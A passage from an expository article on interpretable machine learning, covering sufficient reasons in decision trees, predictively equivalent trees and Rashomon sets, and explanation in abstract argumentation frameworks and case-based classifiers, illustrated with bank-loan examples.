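| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a given prediction? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

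It is easy to find a minimal reason in a tree but hard to find a smallest one. The procedure that frees features can end with a reason of four features when another has only two, and no known method always avoids this without potentially examining an enormous number of combinations.

The difficulty matters less on short paths. A path with six features has only 64 subsets, so a computer can check them all almost instantly to find the smallest reason on that path. With 40 features, there are about a trillion subsets.

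Finding a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction is easier for linear models than for trees. A linear model adds up a contribution from each feature, so a program can rank the features by how far each could move the total and keep the top ones until the remaining features can't change the prediction. But linear models do worse on counting, and Barceló and colleagues conclude that neither type of model is clearly more interpretable.

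Ensembles lose the advantage of single trees because leaves in different trees can combine to change the vote. If each tree has ten leaves, two trees have at most 100 combinations of leaves, but 50 trees could have up to 10⁵⁰. This helps explain why Bassan and colleagues found that several kinds of explanation can still be computed in polynomial time for an ensemble with a small, fixed number of trees, even if the trees are large. If the number of trees can grow, the problems are hard even when each tree is tiny. For linear models, they are hard with an ensemble of just two.

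These classifications describe the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues that they don't determine what is practical, because modern logic solvers often handle large problems of kinds that are hard in theory. The table is therefore better evidence that trees can always be explained quickly than that other models can't be explained.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

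Explanations can be shorter if they allow some exceptions. Marques-Silva notes that a set of features is sufficient exactly when the prediction stays the same with probability 1, given the values of those features. Lowering the required probability to 95%, for example, can allow smaller sets to qualify.

This can give odd results. In the bank's tree, seven of the eight combinations of flags lead to review. If all eight are equally likely, a random application goes to review 87.5% of the time, so with a required probability of 85%, the shortest explanation of A's review is the empty set.

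The calculation also depends on which inputs are likely. Marques-Silva assumes for simplicity that all values are equally likely and that features are independent. If each flag instead occurs independently in 5% of applications, only about 14% of applications go for review, so the empty set explains nothing and the same tree and applicant need a different explanation.

When exceptions are accepted, the procedure that frees one feature at a time can also keep a feature it doesn't need. If all combinations are equally likely, the probability of review is 87.5% with no flags fixed. Fixing "no flag 1" lowers it to 75%, and adding "no flag 2" lowers it to 50%. Adding a feature can therefore make an explanation worse, which never happens with exact reasons. If the procedure frees A's flag 3 first, the probability drops from 100% to 50%, so it fixes that flag again. It then frees the other two and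 stops at {flag 3}, although the empty set, at 87.5%, also meets the 85% requirement.

For a single tree, a program can calculate these probabilities exactly by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. But unlike the full path, an explanation that holds 95% of the time doesn't guarantee the prediction, so two applicants could match on every feature in it and get different decisions.

### Does redundancy make trees uninterpretable?

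In their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues measure interpretability by how succinct explanations are, and on that basis conclude that decision trees "ought not be deemed interpretable". They acknowledge that interpretability is generally seen as subjective and has no rigorous definition.

Even on that measure, a redundant path is not necessarily long. One tree in the 2020 paper predicts whether somebody will play tennis. For a humid, overcast day, its path has two conditions, "high humidity" and "overcast", but "overcast" alone is enough for the prediction. Half of the path is redundant, but most people could still read it easily. In the trees limited to a depth of six, a redundant path typically contained one or two unnecessary features. Length is a much stronger objection to a path with 40 tests.

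Removing redundant conditions does not always make an explanation short, either. Applicant C's explanation needs all three conditions on her path, and under a policy with 50 flags it would need 50. Explanations of any other model that applied the same policy would need them too, so the length comes from the policy rather than the tree.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* and, following it, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) instead treat a model as interpretable if a program can compute its explanations efficiently. Trees do well on most questions by that standard, though the first paper doesn't claim that it is the right notion of interpretability. Izza and colleagues come close to this view. They say the informal idea that trees are interpretable is justified because rigorous explanations can be computed efficiently, not because the paths are short.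 Their evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than their slogan, namely that people should not assume a path is the shortest explanation available.

The more serious problem is that people may assume every condition on a path was needed. A's path accurately records three tests, but if the bank's letter gave all three results as reasons for her review, she might conclude that not having flag 1 had counted against her. Izza and colleagues worry that a doctor might focus on unnecessary conditions instead of the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis. In both cases, the path is still faithful to the computation.

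A minimal reason avoids that mistake but, like a path with its repeated tests merged, doesn't show every test the tree ran. It can also omit the probability at the leaf. In the tennis tree, two leaves predict that somebody will play, one with 83.3% confidence. "Overcast" guarantees that prediction, but an overcast day could reach either leaf, so the confidence isn't fixed. If a bank made decisions by comparing such a number with a cut-off, the explanation would have to determine which side of the cut-off the number falls on. Marques-Silva's definition of an explanation can do this because it requires a numerical output to stay within a chosen distance of its original value.

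People can misread a minimal reason too. B might think {flag 1} means that clearing that flag would get him approved, but his contrastive explanation includes both flags.

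## Different trees for the same predictions or the same data

Suppose the bank reverses the order of its tests, so that the tree checks flag 3 first, then flag 2, then flag 1. Every applicant still gets the same result, but the path for applicant B, who has flags 1 and 3, changes from "flag 1" to "flag 3".

Both paths are faithful to the computation because each lists the one test that its tree ran on him. But neither gives the only reason for his review, since either flag is enough for a review under the bank's policy.

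### One policy, six trees

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same prediction on every possible input. The bank's policy has six equivalent trees with no unnecessary tests, one for each order of the three flags. B's path is "flag 1" in two of them and "flag 3" in another two. The last two trees check flag 2 first, so his path is "no flag 2" followed by "flag 1" in one and "flag 3" in the other. None of the six paths lists both of his flags, because the first flag the tree finds ends the path.

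A bank could exploit this. Suppose flag 1 means the applicant lives in a certain neighbourhood, and the bank would rather not mention it. If the tree tests flag 1 last, only applicants with no other flag will see it in their letters. No decision changes, and every letter faithfully reports the tree's computation. B's contrastive explanation would expose the neighbourhood flag, since it includes both of his flags whichever tree the bank uses.

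A tree can end up with an odd choice of tests without anyone intending it. Zantema's 1998 technical report *Decision Trees* gives an example with 16 cases and three yes-or-no features, p, q and r. The outcome is positive exactly when q and r are both "yes". But p is "yes" in five of the six positive cases and only two of the ten negative ones, so the standard training method, which picks the most informative test at each step, puts p at the root. Every path therefore includes p, although no prediction depends on it, and the tree has to test q and r on both sides of p.

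### What the order of tests affects

People often summarise a tree by scoring each feature's importance. Gini importance, a common score, is based on impurity, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among the cases that reach a test. If a share p of those cases is positive, their impurity is 2p(1 − p). A feature's score is the total reduction in impurity from its tests, with each test weighted by the share of cases that reach it.

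McTavish and colleagues apply this to an outcome that is positive only when two features are both "yes", where each feature is "yes" half the time, independently of the other. A quarter of all cases are positive, so the impurity at the root is 0.375. The first test separates out half of the cases, which are all negative, and leaves the other half evenly split, with an impurity of 0.5. This lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.25, a reduction of 0.125 that is credited to the first feature. The second test removes the remaining 0.25, so whichever feature the tree tests second looks twice as important, even though the two features play identical roles.

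With ten such features, the same arithmetic gives the last test 512 times as much credit as the first. McTavish and colleagues trained three equivalent trees on data of this kind, with two irrelevant features added. The scores varied widely between the trees, and some relevant features scored about as low as the irrelevant ones.

Some other scores avoid the problem because they use only the model's outputs. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become, so it is the same for equivalent trees.

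The order of tests also matters when a value is missing. If the bank has no record of flag 1 for B, the original tree can't get past its root. The reversed tree finds flag 3 and sends him for review without testing flag 1.

### Replacing the tree with a formula

To remove the effect of order, McTavish and colleagues convert each tree into a logical formula. They join the paths to the tree's positive leaves with "or", then simplify the result with the Quine-McCluskey method. This method finds every minimal set of conditions that guarantees a positive prediction, then picks a smallest collection of those sets that covers all the positive cases. They do the same for the negative leaves.

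The formula for review in the bank's original tree is "flag 1, or no flag 1 and flag 2, or no flag 1 and no flag 2 and flag 3". It simplifies to "flag 1 or flag 2 or flag 3", as do the formulas for the other five trees.

McTavish and colleagues prove that the formula is "faithful", meaning that it gives the same prediction as the tree on every complete input. This is faithfulness to the function the tree computes. By design, the formula omits the order of tests that a path records, so it does not describe the tree's computation.

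A smallest formula can also leave out a minimal sufficient reason. If the policy is to review new customers with flag 2 and existing customers with flag 3, the smallest formula lists only those two cases. But anyone with both flags is reviewed, whether new or existing, so having both flags is a third minimal sufficient reason. McTavish and colleagues use a longer formula, called the Blake canonical form, when they need every such reason.

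For a record with missing values, the formula gives a prediction exactly when every way of filling them in would lead the tree to that prediction. In that case, the values the software fills in make no difference. If flag 2 is missing from applicant A's record and the software assumes "no", the formula shows that the assumption is harmless, because flag 3 already guarantees her review.

To measure how often this helps, the researchers deleted values at random from four datasets and used trees up to three tests deep. When each yes-or-no feature was missing half the time, the formulas determined the prediction in 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the paths did. The advantage was smaller when they deleted whole original features, so that losing someone's age, for example, removed every test of age at once.

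The formula can also save money. In another experiment, each feature had a random cost, and a program learned which one to buy next, stopping once the features it had bought guaranteed the prediction. On all four datasets, this cost less on average than buying features in the order of the tree's tests. McTavish and colleagues suggest that people could look at one simple tree while the software gathers features in a cheaper order, and they call this procedure "completely faithful" to the tree. Its predictions do match the tree's, but an explanation read off the tree would no longer be faithful by construction to the computation. If a doctor read a patient her path from the displayed tree, for example, the path might include a test that nobody had run.

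### How many good trees are duplicates

McTavish and colleagues also counted equivalent trees among those that fit a dataset well. They used the program TreeFARMS to list every tree up to three tests deep whose score was within 0.02 of the best. The score is the share of cases the tree gets wrong plus 0.01 for each leaf. So compared with the best tree, a tree could qualify with the same error rate and two more leaves, or with the same number of leaves and an error rate 2 percentage points higher.

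The table gives averages over five splits of each dataset. A trivial split is a final test that leads to the same prediction whatever its result.

| Dataset | What the trees predict | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Arrest within two years | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | Whether someone accepts a coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | High or low rating | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
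| Wisconsin | Malignant or benign tumour | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |
| FICO | Repayment of credit | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 |
| Netherlands | Reoffending | 926 | 265 | 114 |
| Broward | Reoffending | 4,242 | 1,741 | 899 |
| Spiral | Which of two artificial spirals a point is on | 58 | 38 | 20 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Whether the first player won | 354 | 196 | 72 |
| Iris Virginica | Species of flower | 196 | 72 | 44 |
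| Iris Versicolor | Species of flower | 168 | 73 | 28 |
| Iris Setosa | Species of flower | 2 | 2 | 2 |

COMPAS has about six near-optimal trees for every distinct function, and trivial splits account for 8,872 of the 10,650 surplus trees. Once trees with trivial splits are excluded, removing the other duplicates cuts the remaining count by 39% to 63% on every dataset except Iris Setosa, where a single test is enough. These duplicates are more interesting because they include trees that reach the same predictions through different tests.

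### A dispute about the method

In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (posted in September 2025 and revised that October), Marques-Silva and Ignatiev agree that the duplicates matter but object to how McTavish and colleagues find them.

They show that the conversion to a formula can take exponential time. They construct a family of trees with 6r + 3 nodes in which a single input has 2ʳ minimal sufficient reasons, so any method that lists every reason soon becomes impractical as the trees grow. They ran SymPy, the library that McTavish and colleagues used, on these trees. It took 40 seconds on a tree with 33 nodes and about 46 minutes on one with 39. They stopped the run on a tree with 45 nodes after nearly 42 hours.

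They designed these trees to be difficult, and the counts in the table come from trees with at most seven tests each, so slow conversion is no reason to doubt the counts. But McTavish and colleagues ran into the same limit with deeper trees. On two datasets the conversion did not finish within 12 hours, and they had to use a partial version.

The other objection is that the method might classify equivalent trees as different, because a function can have more than one smallest formula. Suppose a bank reviews every application whose three flags are not all the same. One smallest formula is "flag 1 without flag 2, or flag 2 without flag 3, or flag 3 without flag 1". Another is "flag 2 without flag 1, or flag 3 without flag 2, or flag 1 without flag 3". Both describe the same applications, but if a program produced one formula for one tree and the other for an equivalent tree, comparing the formulas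 would wrongly suggest that the trees differ.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call the method unsound in the introduction to their response, but in the detailed discussion they accept that it is correct if the program sorts its inputs and always makes the same choice between equally short formulas. The proof by McTavish and colleagues requires both conditions. It is still unclear whether SymPy always makes the same choice. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report in a footnote that McTavish and colleagues, commenting on a draft, said they had analysed SymPy's code and tested its results. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev answer that this is not a formal guarantee. If the method did fail, it could only miss equivalences, so the numbers of distinct functions in the table might be too high but not too low.

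A faster test, which doesn't need the formula, compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different prediction. If the conditions on any two such paths can hold together, some input gets different predictions, so the trees are not equivalent. If they never can, the trees are equivalent, because every input follows exactly one path in each. In the bank's original and reversed trees, every path to review requires a flag and the path to approval requires that there are none, so no input can follow a path to review in one tree and the path to approval in the other.

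This test takes polynomial time. It took 3.7 seconds to compare a 1,203-node tree from the difficult family with a copy that had one leaf changed. Zantema had already described a different fast test for trees with yes-or-no features. Handling missing values doesn't require the formula either, since a program can follow both branches wherever a value is missing and check whether all the leaves it reaches give the same prediction. McTavish and colleagues give a method of this kind in an appendix.

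Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that two models are predictively equivalent if and only if they have the same minimal sufficient reasons for every class. The function a model computes determines these reasons, and the reasons determine the function because an input gets a class exactly when it matches at least one of that class's sufficient reasons. The result holds for any kind of model. If a neural network computed the bank's policy, B would have the same two minimal sufficient reasons as with the tree, even though the network has no paths.

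### Trees that disagree but fit equally well

Equivalent trees give each applicant the same outcome, but many other trees fit the same data about equally well and compute different functions.

The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose performance is within a chosen margin of the best. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a version relative to a satisfactory reference model f₀. A model f belongs to the set if err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε, where err is the error rate on a test dataset and ε is the margin. This limits only the total number of errors, so two models in the set can err on different people.

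Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans. A tree that refuses applicants with high debt misclassifies 100 of the loans, and a tree that refuses applicants with short employment misclassifies 102. With a margin of 1 percentage point, both trees are in the set. If an applicant has high debt and short employment, both trees refuse her, but the reason is debt in one path and short employment in the other. If she has high debt and long employment, the first tree refuses her and the second approves her.

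Either letter would be faithful to the tree that produced it, and hers mentions debt because the bank picked the tree that uses debt. But a gap of two loans in 1,000 could easily reverse with another 1,000 records, so the data do not show that debt is the right reason.

The data do rule out a great many trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ different trees of depth four, and the near-optimal ones are often a tiny fraction of these. The 2,135 functions for COMPAS could also be similar to one another, since two functions count as distinct if they differ on a single possible input. The count alone doesn't show how many real people would get a different prediction from another function in the set.

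### Using the whole set

Cynthia Rudin's research group, which includes McTavish and Heile, treats the abundance of good trees as an opportunity. An algorithm first finds all the trees that fit well, and then a person chooses among them, an approach Heile and colleagues call the Rashomon set paradigm. The person might want the fairest tree, one that uses certain features, or one that agrees with what experts believe about causes. These preferences are hard to build into a training algorithm in advance, but a program can check each tree against them once it has the complete list.

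Producing the list is difficult because existing exact methods need time and memory that grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. PRAXIS, the new algorithm, uses a quick method to build a good tree below each possible test. If even that tree scores too badly, PRAXIS discards the test. Otherwise, it explores further. Heile and colleagues report that PRAXIS is orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and regularly finds almost all of the set.

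"Almost all" is enough to show that a good tree without a certain feature exists, because one example proves it, but not to show that every good tree uses the feature, since the missing trees might be exceptions.

It also matters whether one tree is used for all cases or a tree is chosen for each case. McTavish and colleagues chose a tree for each case, using any near-optimal tree that could make a prediction despite the missing values. Most cases got a prediction even when more than half of the values were missing, with accuracy comparable to the best tree's on complete data. But if a bank did this, two applicants could face different policies because of gaps in their records. Each path would be faithful to its own tree, but the applicants would still need to know why the bank had used different trees.

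The group's Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) measures how important each feature is across the whole set instead of in one tree. It draws many random samples from the data, finds the Rashomon set for each, and calculates every feature's importance to every tree. The resulting distribution for each feature can show, for example, that it matters a lot in some good trees and not at all in others.

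Duplicates distort this distribution because a function that many trees can express is counted many times. McTavish and colleagues corrected RID by keeping one tree from each equivalent group, then tested it on artificial data for which they had defined the correct answer. The correction reduced the average distance from the correct answer by a little over a fifth for each of the three features, from 0.120 to 0.092, from 0.136 to 0.105 and from 0.232 to 0.182.

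On COMPAS, the correction made age and juvenile crimes look less important and prior offences more important. These changes were statistically significant but small, with the cumulative distributions differing by at most about 4 to 7 percentage points. On the Netherlands data, the largest differences for the features that mattered were between 15 and 23 points.

### From the model to the world

Even if every good tree gives the same reason, that reason may not be what causes the outcome. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have low savings. Of these, 90% drive old cars and 30% fail to repay. Of the others, 10% drive old cars and 5% fail to repay. Within each group, car age makes no difference to repayment.

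If the bank records cars but not savings, it will find that 27.5% of borrowers with old cars fail to repay, compared with 7.5% of those with newer cars. A tree that tests the age of the car will predict fairly well. When it refuses an applicant, the path faithfully shows her old car as the reason, and the tree might have approved her with a newer one. But buying a newer car would not make her more likely to repay, and might make her less likely to if she spent her savings on it.

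Examining the whole Rashomon set would not reveal that the car is a proxy for savings. None of the trees can test savings, so all the good ones may test the car. To discover the proxy, the bank would need to collect other data or find out what happens when people change cars.

The outcome can be a proxy as well. The COMPAS labels record whether people were arrested, which depends on the police as well as on what those people did. A path that faithfully explains a prediction of arrest is therefore weak evidence about crime. McTavish and colleagues describe the COMPAS labels as arrests, but the Broward and Netherlands labels as showing whether someone "committed another crime", although records can include only crimes that somebody detected.

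Feature importance has the same limit. In the artificial data that McTavish and colleagues used to test RID, the first two features influence the third, and the third influences the outcome. They took the correct importance scores from a model that uses only the third feature, so the first two score zero. Those scores make sense for prediction, because the first two features add nothing once the third is known. But changing either of the first two could still change the outcome.

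## How an argumentation framework reaches and explains a verdict

In an argumentation framework, whether an argument is accepted depends on whether its attackers are accepted, which in turn depends on their own attackers. Phan Minh Dung introduced these frameworks in 1995. *Question-Based Explainability in Abstract Argumentation* (Besnard, Doutre and colleagues, 2022) restates his definitions.

Suppose a loan officer's file contains three arguments. Argument c is that the bank should approve the loan because the applicant repaid all her earlier loans. Argument b, which attacks c, is that her income is too low for this loan. Argument a, which attacks b, is that the income figure is out of date because she has changed jobs.

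A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The most cautious rule of acceptance starts with the arguments that have no attackers, adds every argument that they defend, and repeats this until nothing is left to add. The result is the grounded extension. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, and in a finite framework the sequence F(∅), F(F(∅)), … reaches it.

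Nothing attacks a, so the first round gives {a}. Since a attacks b, the only attacker of c, the second round gives {a, c}. A third round adds nothing, so c is accepted and the bank approves the loan.

The officer then comes to believe that the letter about the new job is forged. He adds this as argument d, which attacks a.

| Round | Accepted without d | Accepted with d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
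| 2 | a, c | d, b |
| 3 | a, c | d, b |

Now d defeats a, the only attacker of b, so b survives and defeats c. This reverses the verdict on the loan, although b, c and the attack between them have not changed.

The calculation uses only the graph, so replacing the text of every argument with nonsense while keeping the attacks would not change the verdict. The text may show why the officer thought one argument attacked another, but those attacks are inputs to the calculation.

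### What the explanation has to include

In the original verdict, c is accepted because a defends it and a has no surviving attacker. The defense alone doesn't explain the verdict, because a still attacks b, and so still defends c, after the officer adds d and c fails.

This explanation does not guarantee the verdict the way a tree's path does, because a new argument can overturn the verdict even if every attack in the explanation still holds.

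One way to complete the explanation is to include every argument from which a chain of attacks leads to c, along with the attacks between them. This part of the graph corresponds to the path taken through a decision tree. In the larger file, it includes all four arguments, but it would leave out a dispute about another applicant.

In *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, Borg and Bex (2024) use the number of attacks in these chains to classify arguments as attackers or defenders. The argument at the start of a chain is a direct or indirect attacker if the number is odd, and a defender if it is even. An argument can be both if it starts chains of both kinds.

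Their definition of a relevant argument leaves out any argument that attacks itself, since no rule based on defence can accept one. But such an argument can still affect a verdict. If x attacks both itself and y, and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension is empty. Without x, it would contain y, so a full explanation of why y is not accepted has to include x.

An explanation should also include the attacks. Besnard and colleagues point out that a framework's output is already a selection of arguments, so explaining it with another selection may not help much. They instead use parts of the graph as explanations, which show both the arguments and the attacks between them.

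### When arguments attack each other

Suppose one valuer argues that a house is worth £250,000 (argument e) and another argues that it is worth £200,000 (argument f). Each argument attacks the other, so neither is free of attackers, and the grounded extension is empty.

Dung defined other rules that can select one side of a dispute. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and it defends all of them. It is complete if it also contains every argument it defends. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in a larger admissible set. A stable extension has no attacks between its members and attacks every argument outside it. In the valuers' dispute, {e} and {f} are each preferred and stable.

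When there are several extensions, someone also has to decide what counts as acceptance. Credulous acceptance requires an argument to be in at least one extension, and sceptical acceptance requires it to be in all of them.

The framework can also include an objection, g, that the house is worth less than the £150,000 loan. Both valuations attack g, and g attacks h, the argument that the house is adequate security. The preferred extensions are {e, h} and {f, h}. Because h is in both, a bank that uses sceptical acceptance under the preferred rule accepts the house as security. Under the grounded rule it does not, because the two valuations attack each other and neither is accepted, which leaves h undefended against g.

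The graph is the same in both cases, so an explanation of the bank's verdict must include the rule for accepting arguments as well as the graph. Even a small graph can allow many answers. In one graph with nine arguments, Besnard and colleagues list 14 admissible sets, nine of them complete and four preferred, while the grounded extension is empty.

These differences arise only when attacks form a cycle. In a finite framework without cycles, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

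The rules also differ in how much computation they need. To find the grounded extension, a program can accept every argument without attackers, delete the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeat. It processes each attack only once, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, a survey of explanation by argumentation, note that some classifiers rely on the grounded extension being tractable.

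Sceptical acceptance under the preferred rule is much harder to compute. Thirty separate disagreements like the valuers' produce 2³⁰ preferred extensions, which is more than a billion. A program doesn't have to list them all, but in the worst case the problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete, the same level of difficulty as finding a short sufficient reason in a tree ensemble or a neural network. The applicant also has more to check, since she would have to confirm that every preferred extension includes the argument.

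### Whether the rest of the graph can matter

The upstream part of the graph is a complete explanation only if the arguments outside it can't affect the verdict. Directionality ensures this. Gratie describes it using unattacked sets, which are sets of arguments that no argument outside the set attacks. Under a directional rule, the choice of accepted arguments within an unattacked set depends only on the arguments in the set and the attacks between them. An argument and everything upstream of it always form an unattacked set, because anything that attacks a member is also upstream.

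The grounded rule is directional. Whether a set S defends an argument in U depends on that argument's attackers and their attackers, all of which are in U. So F(S) ∩ U = F_U(S ∩ U), where F_U is the same calculation on U alone. Both calculations start from the empty set, so they give the same result for U after every round.

The complete and preferred rules are also directional. If a set is admissible within U, it remains admissible in the whole graph, because no argument outside U can attack it.

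The stable rule is not directional, as Borg and Bex show with an example of two arguments, one of which attacks itself, and no attack between them. In the loan case, a clerk might add z to the original file. It is a self-contradictory statement about somebody else's application, and it attacks only itself. The set {a, c} is still the grounded extension and the only preferred one, but there is no longer a stable extension. A stable extension would have to either contain z, which is ruled out because z attacks itself, or attack z, which no other argument does.

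Argument c was in the only stable extension before z was added, but the framework now has none. To explain this faithfully, the bank would have to tell the applicant about z, a statement unrelated to her loan.

### Sufficient and necessary arguments

Even under a directional rule, the upstream part can contain many arguments that aren't needed for the verdict. Borg and Bex define shorter explanations of acceptance. A set of relevant arguments is sufficient for an argument if it contains no internal attacks and defends both itself and that argument against all attackers. It is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. An argument is necessary for another if it belongs to every admissible set that contains the other.

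In the first version of the loan file, {a} is sufficient for c, and a is also necessary. After the officer adds d, {a} is no longer sufficient because it can't defend itself. The definition of sufficiency requires the set to defend itself, a condition missing from the statement "a defends c".

In the valuers' case, {e} and {f} are each minimally sufficient for h, and neither valuation is necessary. Borg and Bex prove that the necessary arguments are exactly those in every sufficient set.

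Minimality matters here because a sufficient set can contain an argument that doesn't help the defense. In an example from Borg and Bex, an argument p has one attacker, q, which is attacked by both r and s. Arguments r and r′ attack each other, as do s and s′. Either r or s alone is sufficient for p. But {r, s′} also meets the definition, even though s′ attacks s, one of the defenders of p. Borg and Bex acknowledge that s′ does not defend p in any extension. Requiring a minimal set excludes s′, since r is sufficient without it.

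"Sufficient" is also a weaker guarantee here than it is for a tree. This framework has four preferred extensions, and p is in all of them except {q, r′, s′}. So {r} is sufficient for p, but p is not sceptically accepted. The definition guarantees only that any complete extension containing r also contains p. A tree's sufficient reason lists values that the applicant has, so it determines her prediction. A bank that gave r as the reason for accepting p would also have to explain why it accepted r.

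Borg and Bex explain why an argument is not accepted by identifying which other arguments are necessary for its rejection, meaning that removing any one of them would lead to its acceptance. In the file with the forged letter, removing either b or d would get the loan approved, but removing a would not, because b would then have no attacker. This is closer to a contrastive explanation. The applicant learns that she could either show that the letter is genuine or answer the objection about her income.

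### Dispute trees

A dispute tree shows why an argument is accepted by setting out a dispute between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent puts forward the argument in question at the root. The opponent's arguments below each proponent argument are all the arguments that attack it. The proponent then answers each opponent argument with one counterattack, placed directly below it.

For the original loan file, the tree is a single branch in which the proponent puts forward c, the opponent replies with b, and the proponent answers with a. If the tree is finite and every branch ends with the proponent, the argument at the root is in the grounded extension. The arguments at the ends of the branches have no attackers, so they are accepted in the first round. The proponent's other arguments are then accepted in turn, up to the root, because each of their attackers is attacked by an argument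 already accepted.

The explanation must include every attacker of the proponent's arguments, since any one of them might succeed, but it needs only one successful reply to each. This keeps the explanation short without losing the guarantee. Adding a second reply or an unrelated dispute would not change the verdict. Only adding a new attacker of one of the proponent's arguments or removing one of the proponent's counterattacks could change it.

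When arguments attack each other, the contest may never end. For example, a tree for the £250,000 valuation alternates between e and f forever. The proponent always has an answer, so e belongs to an admissible set. But no branch ends in an unattacked argument, so e is not in the grounded extension.

A dispute tree can also be far larger than the graph it explains, because it repeats an argument each time a branch reaches it. Suppose the proponent's argument has two attackers, one reply answers both, that reply has two attackers of its own, and so on. After 20 such stages, the graph has only 61 arguments, but the tree has more than a million branches. Software can avoid this by showing each argument once, though the picture then looks less like a tree.

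Čyras and colleagues say that dispute trees often come with theoretical guarantees, including that an explanation exists, that it establishes the argument's status, and that everything in it contributes to the result.

### Classifying a new case from past ones

Case-based reasoning with abstract argumentation (AA-CBR) is a classifier that is itself an argumentation framework. Its arguments are past cases, each with a set of features and one of two outcomes. The designer also chooses a default outcome, represented by a default argument that usually has no features.

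One past case attacks another if they have different outcomes and the attacker is more specific. In the simplest version, this means that the attacker has all the other case's features and at least one more. To avoid unnecessary attacks, a case doesn't attack another if some case between them in specificity already has the attacker's outcome. The same rules apply to the default argument. The new case attacks every past case that is irrelevant to it, meaning one with a feature that the new case lacks.

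The program then computes the grounded extension. If the default argument is in it, the new case gets the default outcome; otherwise, it gets the other outcome.

Suppose a bank approves applicants by default. It has refused one applicant who had a missed payment and approved another who had a missed payment and a guarantor. A new applicant has a missed payment and a long employment record.

The refused case attacks the default, and the approved case attacks the refused one. The new applicant has no guarantor, so her case attacks the approved one. Nothing attacks her case, so the first round accepts it. Her case defends the refused case against the approved one, so the second round accepts the refused case too. The refused case defeats the default, so the bank refuses her.

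The dispute tree follows the same steps. The proponent starts with the default approval, and the opponent cites the earlier refusal for a missed payment. The proponent cites the approval of someone who also had a guarantor, and the opponent replies that this applicant doesn't have one. If she found a guarantor, the approved case would become relevant to her and the verdict would change. Her employment record isn't in the tree because no past case mentions it.

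A decision tree with two tests could compute the same function, and her path would be "missed payment, no guarantor". The dispute tree also shows the past decisions that led to the verdict. If the bank wrongly refused the earlier applicant, she can see that her own refusal depends on that mistake.

### Reusing a dispute tree for another applicant

Paulino-Passos and Toni showed in *On Monotonicity of Dispute Trees as Explanations for Case-Based Reasoning* (2022) that a dispute tree for AA-CBR, like a decision tree's path, can also guarantee the predictions for other applicants. They use arbitrated dispute trees, which mark each case as winning or losing. All of a winning case's attackers appear below it as losers, and each losing case has one winning attacker below it.

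Their example is an invented set of credit decisions.

| Age | Income (£ thousands) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | Refused (default) |
| 20 | 100 | Approved |
| 32 | 40 | Approved |
| 40 | 30 | Approved |
| 60 | 42 | Refused |
| 86 | 150 | Approved |

A past case is relevant to a new applicant if its age and income both lie between the default's values and the applicant's. For an applicant aged 90 with an income of £200,000, one dispute tree starts with the default refusal, which the approval at age 40 attacks. The refusal at age 60 attacks that approval, but the approval at age 86 defeats that refusal. The approval at age 40 therefore stands and defeats the default, so the classifier approves the applicant.

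The same tree settles the case of an applicant aged 50 with £50,000. Only two cases in the tree are relevant to him, the default and the approval at age 40. The approval is the more specific of the two and is marked as winning. The tree lists every attacker of a winning case, and the approval has only one, the refusal at age 60. That refusal is irrelevant to him, so his own case attacks it. The approval therefore stands, and he is approved.

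Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that this always works if, on every branch, the most specific past case relevant to the new applicant is a winner. The adapted tree is then a valid dispute tree for the new applicant, and the verdict is the same as before. They call the procedure "correct by construction". Conclusions drawn from different trees therefore never contradict each other, and a person never has to withdraw a conclusion after seeing more trees.

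They contrast this with a counterfactual explanation, which shows a similar applicant who got a different outcome. The 50-year-old with £50,000 might be told that the classifier approves him but would refuse him at age 75 with £43,000. He might reasonably infer that he would still be approved after a smaller change, to age 65 and £45,000, but the classifier refuses that application. The explanation reports both outcomes correctly and still leads him to a false conclusion.

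Even with this guarantee, a dispute tree often can't be used to decide another applicant's case. If the most specific relevant case on any branch is a losing one, the tree can't be reused, because it doesn't list all the attackers of a losing case. An applicant aged 19 with £110,000 is approved and one aged 21 with the same income is refused, but the 90-year-old's tree can't be used to decide either case. Paulino-Passos and Toni did not measure how often reuse would be possible in real applications. Their result also requires either a set of cases in which no two have identical features but different outcomes, or a variant of the method that prevents the cycles such pairs cause.

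The example also shows that a dispute tree would explain a decision faithfully even if the policy behind it were not sensible. With these cases, the classifier approves a 70-year-old who earns £35,000 but refuses one who earns £50,000, because the higher income makes the refusal at age 60 relevant.

### How accurate these classifiers are

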